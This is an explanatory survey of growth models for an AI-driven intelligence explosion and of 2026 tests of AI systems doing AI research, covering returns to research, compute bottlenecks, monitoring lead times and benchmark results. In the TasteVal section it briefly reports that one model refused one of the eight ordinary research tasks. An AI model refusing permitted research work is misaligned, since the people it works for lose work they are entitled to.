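If generation times can shrink, Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let Aₙ be ability after n passes. A singularity occurs if and only if both of these hold:

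- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- Aₙ eventually exceeds every finite level

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many passes are complete by any date, so ability is still finite. If Aₙ has an upper limit, even infinitely many passes can't take ability past that limit. If the sum is finite and Aₙ has no upper limit, all the passes are complete by a finite date, and together they take ability past every level.

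Generation times of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to two years. If the times are instead 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the condition fails because their sum grows without limit, although so slowly that the first million generations would take only about 14 years.

Even very large gains per pass can't produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops, only the second of which has a singularity. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A.

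If both loops in Ord's comparison start at A = 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. The second reaches only about 11 after ten years, and its singularity arrives after about a century. So whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast or dangerous the next few years would be.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* gets a similar result by adding a delay to the research equation. If new software starts to contribute only after some fixed time, however short, there is no singularity for any value of r, though growth is still faster than exponential when r is above 1. For a delay of three months and r of about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in that time.

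### How short a training run can get

AI research contains many loops with very different generation times. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, improving pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) takes months, and rewriting the software around a model takes seconds. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Retraining the model takes much longer, and Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more.

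*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that retraining would slow the acceleration of progress somewhat but not prevent it. Developers can use a better training method to train a smarter model in the same time, or one as smart as before in half the time. Suppose that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, and developers use the sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run.

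That calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly while training still takes 100 days, the delay is larger. In a rough model with very fast initial progress, Forethought found that software reached infinity in about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Both calculations also assume that developers can spread training over more chips at once, which could fail because some steps have to happen in order.

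Ord reasonably doubts that generation times can shrink indefinitely. A 100-day run would take about a day and a half after six halvings, and eight seconds after twenty. But Forethought's argument needs only the first few halvings if the question is whether AI progress could become ten times faster. A minimum generation time rules out the mathematical singularity but still allows a large acceleration.

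### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord combines these limits into a sequence of phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, provided each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

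A numerical example illustrates the first change of phase. Suppose each generation doubles ability, the first takes 12 months, and each takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If this continued forever, the generation times would add up to 120 months, and ability would reach a singularity at that point. But suppose no generation can take less than one month. The loop reaches that floor after 24 generations, at about month 110, when ability has grown about 17-million-fold. From then on, ability doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year.

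So the equation with a singularity is accurate for 110 of its 120 months and then fails completely. An observer at month 100 could use it to correctly predict the next few months but would be wrong about the end.

The standard equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The second term is negligible while A is small, but it grows faster than the first and stops progress when A reaches K. Nobody knows what K would be for AI. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the physical limits of computing, the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and a shortage of data about some skills. Progress might also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started the loop. In that case, two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

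Economic history may offer a precedent for separate exponential phases. Sandberg describes how the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that a combination of three exponentials fitted better than a single curve heading for infinity. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, with fairly quick transitions between them. Three phases are too few to support much of a prediction about a fourth, and the oldest estimates are rough. But this pattern shows that a long acceleration can consist of a few shifts from one steady growth rate to a faster one.

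### Infinities that come from the scale

A measure can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between failures. Suppose an AI agent makes four errors per 100 hours of work, and the number falls by one each year.

| Year | Errors per 100 hours | Average hours between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 |
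| 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | infinite |

The right-hand column is 25/(1 − t/4), the same curve as in Solomonoff's example. But the middle column shows only that the agent has stopped making errors on this kind of work. That would be a great and perhaps unlikely achievement, but it is possible and doesn't require infinite intelligence.

Physicists have the same problem. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates. The description also contains an infinity at the centre, which remains when the coordinates change.

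METR's time horizon resembles the right-hand column. An agent with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kinds of task, but it could still learn slowly, lack originality or fail at harder problems. Ord also doubts that a measure of task length could drive the feedback loop, because being able to work for longer doesn't by itself shorten the time between generations.

Taking logarithms doesn't create or remove a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), knowledge is the logarithm of computer speed, and both become infinite at the same moment. A singularity therefore depends less on the choice of scale than "faster than exponential" growth does, since a quantity can grow exponentially while its logarithm grows linearly. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as percentage reliability. Ord applies this to software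 efficiency, which is what A usually means. Even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI system good at work that can't be checked automatically.

### How late an observer might notice

A smooth equation gives a single date for the singularity, but real discoveries arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models improvements as arriving at random moments. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and if r is above 1, the average wait for the next one gets shorter as A grows. The date can vary a great deal, but the threshold stays the same. A always reaches infinity in finite time if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or less.

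The paper then examines how soon an observer could distinguish such an acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer sees each improvement immediately and knows both the starting pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once which of the two is happening, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The numbers below assume software that initially doubles about every 4.5 months and an exponent of 1.39, close to a central estimate from past AI research.

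| Size of each improvement | 90% range for the singularity | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

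With many small improvements, the observer gets plenty of data while the acceleration is still mild. In the top row, the pace has risen by about two-thirds when the observer decides. With doublings, it has risen more than elevenfold, and most of the time to respond is gone. Progress in small steps would therefore be much easier to monitor than progress through occasional breakthroughs.

Waiting doesn't make the forecast much more precise relative to the time remaining. With doubling-sized improvements, the singularity is always about 4.2 current doubling times away on average, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1, even as the doubling times get shorter. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, a response that takes 12 months would have to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In this illustration, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at the start, so even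 an immediate response could come too late.

Real observers would know much less about the process. They see finished models instead of individual improvements, they don't know in advance how strong the acceleration would be, and they have to keep watching instead of deciding once. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would reliably reveal it. But observers could also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems already do.

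The unknown exponent may also matter more than the random timing of discoveries. Under the smooth equation, with the same starting pace, the singularity is about 17 months away if m is 1.39 and more than 13 years away if m is 1.04. Even a perfect measurement of m would describe only the range of abilities AI has covered so far, and m could change later. Ord therefore suggests also tracking how generation times change, and perhaps requiring leading companies to report them. A company knows when each training run began and ended, so these times should be far easier to measure than m.

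## Estimates of whether automated AI research would speed itself up

In the simplest growth model, fully automated research speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, if the number of researchers in a field doubles twice while the efficiency of its algorithms doubles three times, each doubling of effort has produced 1.5 doublings of efficiency, so r is 1.5.

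### What past research implies about r

Efficiency here is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.

Research effort is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues explain that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each of three subfields. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two include values below 1. Tadepalli lists other published values, from 0.83 for computer chess to a range of 1 to 4 in Forethought's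 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Counting authors can bias r in either direction, because useful ideas also come from researchers in neighbouring fields, who are not counted. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number of counted ones, total effort grew more slowly than it seemed, and the true r is higher. Counting staff at frontier AI companies instead gives a lower r, about 1.15. This is the language-model trend divided by staff growth, which has been about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 by Tadepalli's figures, although the trend and the staff figures cover different years.

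Chan and colleagues point out a more serious problem, that computing power grew very quickly over the same period. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to extra researchers may have come from extra chips, in which case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped increasing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools, which lowers their values of r.

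### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 (how much extra effort helps) and β = 1.01 (how quickly ideas get harder to find), so r = λ/β is about 1.39. Under full automation, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies that growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on.

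For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At the old pace, 8.5 doublings would have taken a little over three years.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The pace only doubles in the first nine months. If the series continued forever, all the doublings together would take about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up arrives about two months before the modelled pace becomes infinite. The equation is least believable near that point, because any limit it leaves out would probably matter by then. The doubling of the pace in the first nine months is a safer prediction, provided r is 1.39.

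### Researchers who get in each other's way

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow a higher value. The estimate is probably above 1 because the data are thin. One growth rate for effort and one for efficiency are enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not either value on its own. However, AI researchers may help one another so much that λ really is above 1.

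Suppose λ is really 1. If β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and there is no acceleration at all. But the data say more about the ratio than about β alone, so it makes more sense to keep r at 1.39 and lower β too. Research then still speeds up, but more slowly:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
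| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 24 | 44 months |

So the 17 months don't depend much on whether λ is 1.40 or 1, but heavy duplication would change that figure a lot. In the bottom row, software has to become more than ten million times as efficient before the pace rises tenfold, so something else could much more easily stop the acceleration before then.

### Computing power for experiments

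The 17-month calculation also assumes that researchers never run short of chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Nearly all the rest went into experiments. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher could run very few experiments.

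In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can substitute for chips in AI research. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which the ratio of researchers to chips rises when chips become 1 percent more expensive relative to researchers. Tadepalli reports both results. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which means extra researchers could easily make up for missing chips. When they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models, it was about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips.

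Whether automated research would speed itself up then depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at doing so. More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve the problem. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the same chips train a more advanced frontier model, which the experiments then have to match.

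Between these extremes, limited chips would slow research without stopping it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That ceiling would still allow an intelligence explosion, at least for a while. If the formula gives labour and computing equal weight, the ceiling falls to 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

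Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses an elasticity of exactly 1, which removes the ceiling, but with a fixed supply of chips r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the research input. Two ways of estimating that share put r on opposite sides of 1. In one estimate that Tadepalli cites, computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for labour and would cut an r of 1.39 to 0.46. But AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computing they would work only 40 percent more slowly, which implies a labour share of about 78 percent and an r of 1.08. Spending is a good guide only if companies divide their budgets well, and the interviews asked people to imagine a cut that few of them can have experienced. Neither estimate is strong enough evidence to settle whether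 r is above or below 1.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithms also work much better when developers have more computing power for training. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to frontier scale. As Tadepalli describes, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 percent a year.

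If companies stopped adding chips, algorithmic progress might slow a lot. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute has no effect. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until there are more chips.

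However, 9 percent a year is probably too low a forecast for research with a fixed stock of chips, because it excludes every gain that depends on scale, even those that need no more computing power than the leading companies already have. Automated researchers could still look for methods that work well at today's scale. Nobody knows how many such methods remain, because the historical data come from a period when computing power kept growing.

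Data could limit progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers may be able to benefit from filtering web text only once. But automated researchers could keep designing new practice problems for reinforcement learning, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

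### Tasks that still need people, and work that can't be rushed

If people still do a tenth of the research tasks, the earlier formula 1/(1 − f) limits the speed-up to tenfold. That formula assumes that research needs every task in a fixed proportion. Tadepalli instead assumes that progress on some tasks can partly make up for a lack of progress on others, and at his central setting, the limit with unlimited machine labour is about 370-fold. But nobody has measured how far one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli takes his value for this from a general model of AI and economic growth.

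The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, progress may accelerate and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing. If AI cuts one step to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 units, so progress stalls unless AI also becomes useful for the other step.

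Long training runs could delay an acceleration, but Forethought's earlier analysis of retraining found that they wouldn't prevent one. Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, although it's unclear by how much.

A related problem is estimating how much millions of automated researchers would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The standard models assume that each doubling of the research workforce would speed up progress by the same proportion as the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological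 singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into useful parts and the results combined. The article says automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but later.

### Different models, different questions

The published models' conclusions seem contradictory, partly because the models were built to answer different questions. They are also based on different assumptions about how much of AI research machines do and whether anything besides software can grow.

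| Model | Share of AI research done by machines | What grows besides software | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | All | Nothing | How soon would progress be ten times faster? |
| Forethought | All | Nothing | How much progress would fit into a year? |
| Tadepalli | Rising, but never all | Nothing | Would the acceleration last? |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The present share | Nothing in the main calculation | Does the loop already sustain itself? |
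| Davidson and colleagues | All software research | Other technology and the economy | Would growth become explosive? |

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because doing so implies that enough mediocre researchers could replace one brilliant one. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of machine labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the long-run pace.

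Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year and compares it with the growth in company staff, which gives an r of 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons. If research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to computing power. Counting only the software part gives an r of 3.45.

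Both central values are above 1, but the inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. Both values were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this isn't a 49 percent probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

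The capability value could well be too high, since METR's tasks are cleaner than real research, and Naam found much shorter horizons for AI use inside companies. But there is a wide margin for error. If the time horizon doubled every 15 months instead of every 131 days, and the other inputs stayed the same, the value would still be about 1. A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out experiments. It assumes chips only run AI researchers, so the 49 percent figure doesn't account for the most disputed bottleneck.

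### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research, as companies do it now, would already accelerate without more people or chips. Judging by past models, gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of ability, takes roughly 15 percent more training efficiency. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so finding 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point of ability raises research effort by at least that much.

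The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If they gained nothing from AI when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, their productivity rose 9 percent with each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't speed up the parts of research that depend on chips.

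This conclusion also depends on r. If r were 1.89, the upper end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, each point would need to add only about 8 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase, since later models are useful for much more of the work. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The loop seems unlikely to have been self-sustaining over that period as a whole, but the estimate is too rough to show how close it is now.

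### How much progress would fit into a year

Even a feedback loop that fades could produce a large burst of progress, because replacing people with a much bigger automated workforce would immediately speed up research. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation leaves out this initial speed-up. Forethought's model includes it, along with r and an upper limit on how good software can get.

Forethought assumes that 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each thinks 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers in a survey expected this to make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. In Forethought's model, the initial jump in software progress ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

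Suppose software efficiency doubles every three months before full automation, and full automation then makes progress eight times as fast. Suppose also that r is below 1, with each doubling taking 20 percent longer than the last. The first year after automation would still bring eleven doublings instead of four, or nearly three years of software progress at the earlier pace. This would not be a self-sustaining explosion, because progress would slow with each doubling.

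Forethought's values of r range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and software can improve between a million-fold and 10^16-fold before it reaches its limit. With these ranges, the model gives the following probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress at the recent pace | Probability that it fits into one year | Probability that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
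| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall progress, about half of which has recently come from more computing power. Since the model holds computing power fixed, three years of progress means six years' worth of software gains. The upper limit on software is especially uncertain. Forethought estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning, and its estimate of gains beyond that involves a good deal of guesswork. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers, but thinks progress could easily average more than three times the recent pace for a year, and would not reach 30 times without a major change of paradigm.

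### Feedback through chips and the economy

An acceleration becomes more likely if AI also improves hardware. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produced a mathematical singularity within six years.

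Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives similar reasons for expecting a stronger effect from hardware. It puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50 percent through software improvements alone, 65 percent through better chip technology alone and 80 percent through increased chip production alone. The last figure may be highest partly because building another factory doesn't require a new idea, so diminishing returns to research matter less.

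But factories take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. So Davidson and colleagues' six-year figure doesn't contradict Tadepalli's even split, because software progress could start to slow for lack of chips and then speed up again when new ones arrived. Anyone who doubts that software alone can sustain an explosion would still have to explain why this slower acceleration wouldn't happen.

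### Measurements that would narrow the range

More precise statistics on the same historical data won't help much, because the estimates differ mainly in what they measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

Companies could provide better evidence on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to report how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Older figures may already be misleading. OpenAI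 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

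## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

The growth models describe what would happen once machines can do AI research. In 2026 several groups tested how well current systems do it, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one test, the best model used computing power more efficiently than leading human experts. In another, AI agents spent six days on each of two research questions, and expert reviewers firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. AI companies have also begun to publish records of how much of their research is now done by AI.

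### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Besides programming, AI research takes research taste, which is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part of research taste that matters once the problem is chosen. Its eight tasks are typical of AI development, such as pretraining a language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. The tasks are secret so that future models can't train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one, in which the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is that model's average error on good-quality text.

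The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, within 120 hours of real time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same computing budget and coding agent as the models, and the agent wasn't told whether a person or a model was directing it. The experts got 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field, but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the standard.

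If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40, it is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's efficiency often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but excluding that task from all the scores hardly changed the result. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not be better than the experts.

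### Two trends from the same experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared how good each model's final result was, regardless of how quickly the model got there. The two measures have very different trends:

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency with experimental computing | 14.0 months | 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) |
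| Final score | 14.6 months | 14.6 months, with no significant change |

If both trends continued for two more years, models would become 256 times as efficient, but their final scores would only triple.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert gets 20 percent of the final score after one hour, 40 percent after two, 80 percent after ten, 90 percent after twenty and 100 percent after forty. A weak model that improves from 20 to 40 percent doubles both its final score and its efficiency, because it now matches two hours of the expert's work instead of one. A stronger model that improves from 80 to 90 percent also doubles its efficiency, although its score rises by only an eighth. So a steady rise in final scores could produce a sudden acceleration in efficiency once models get close to expert level. If so, the break in December 2025 may not mean that models started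 to gain research skill faster.

The savings in computing are real either way. They matter most if a shortage of chips for experiments is holding research back, because doubling efficiency then has much the same effect as doubling the supply of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the three-month trend also held at the frontier, fully automated research would probably pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for sustaining itself. But if progress depends on results that nobody can reach yet, the slower trend in final scores is more relevant.

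### Known methods and hidden scores

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 final submissions with the published literature to find out how original the models' work was. Most of the less efficient attempts tuned an existing recipe, and most of the more efficient ones combined known methods. No submission had a component new to the literature, and a check of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts found none either.

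But the experts didn't invent anything in this test either. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve the result. The test shows that the best models can match experts at ordinary experimental work, but it gives no evidence about whether models or experts are better at inventing methods.

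The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The best experts started by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

The tasks also have a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and gave the models only a rough description of the goal. Efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores. Still, a reasonable first guess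 is that removing an exact score cuts a model's efficiency by about half.

### Answering an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the fixed score. They invented the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's answer.

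They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data have changed so much that a model trained on older data may fail. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

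The papers themselves were poor. One got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes. The agents were poor judges of what would make a publishable result, and dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded uncreatively, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also failed to backtrack. On the question about tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to look for another, although it had 110 hours left.

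The other two failures were more mundane. The agents judged their resources poorly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and the one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They also followed their instructions less closely as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have gotten them rejected without a review.

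### How much two rejections can prove

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures recurred. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model or its software caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol managed its budget differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

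The reviewers may have been harsher than usual because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Conference reviews are also generally unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments which suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted. But such disagreement mainly affects borderline papers, and neither of these was close to the borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their reading.

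Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, might do better. The team also could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. However, the age of the model can't explain most of the difference from Jaffe and Sherburn's results, because they also tested Opus 4.8 and found it 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert. The same model was therefore close to expert level at choosing experiments for a fixed problem but far below it at answering an open question.

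### Proposals compared with later research

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier stage of research, deciding what to work on. They gave language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published in those areas in 2026.

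A language model compared the problem, motivation, approach and other parts of each idea, giving more weight to the parts that papers rarely share. Human papers overlap little on this measure, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The proposals reached 26 percent of that level in the literature they cited and 18 percent in their ideas. They were more likely to share a problem with a human paper than an approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

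A low match could mean that the models had good ideas that nobody had pursued yet. To check, eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told their source. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the proposals' chance of success at 50 on average, compared with 71 for the human papers. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lower than those that matched one, so most of the unmatched proposals were probably not overlooked opportunities. The reviewers identified 86 percent of the proposals as AI-written, so the blinding didn't work very well.

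Matching human research is a doubtful measure of taste, though. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got by far the worst ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely matched them, but its overall rating of 47 was close to the human papers' 49. The models were also mostly small or inexpensive, so the 18 percent average is weak evidence about what frontier models can do.

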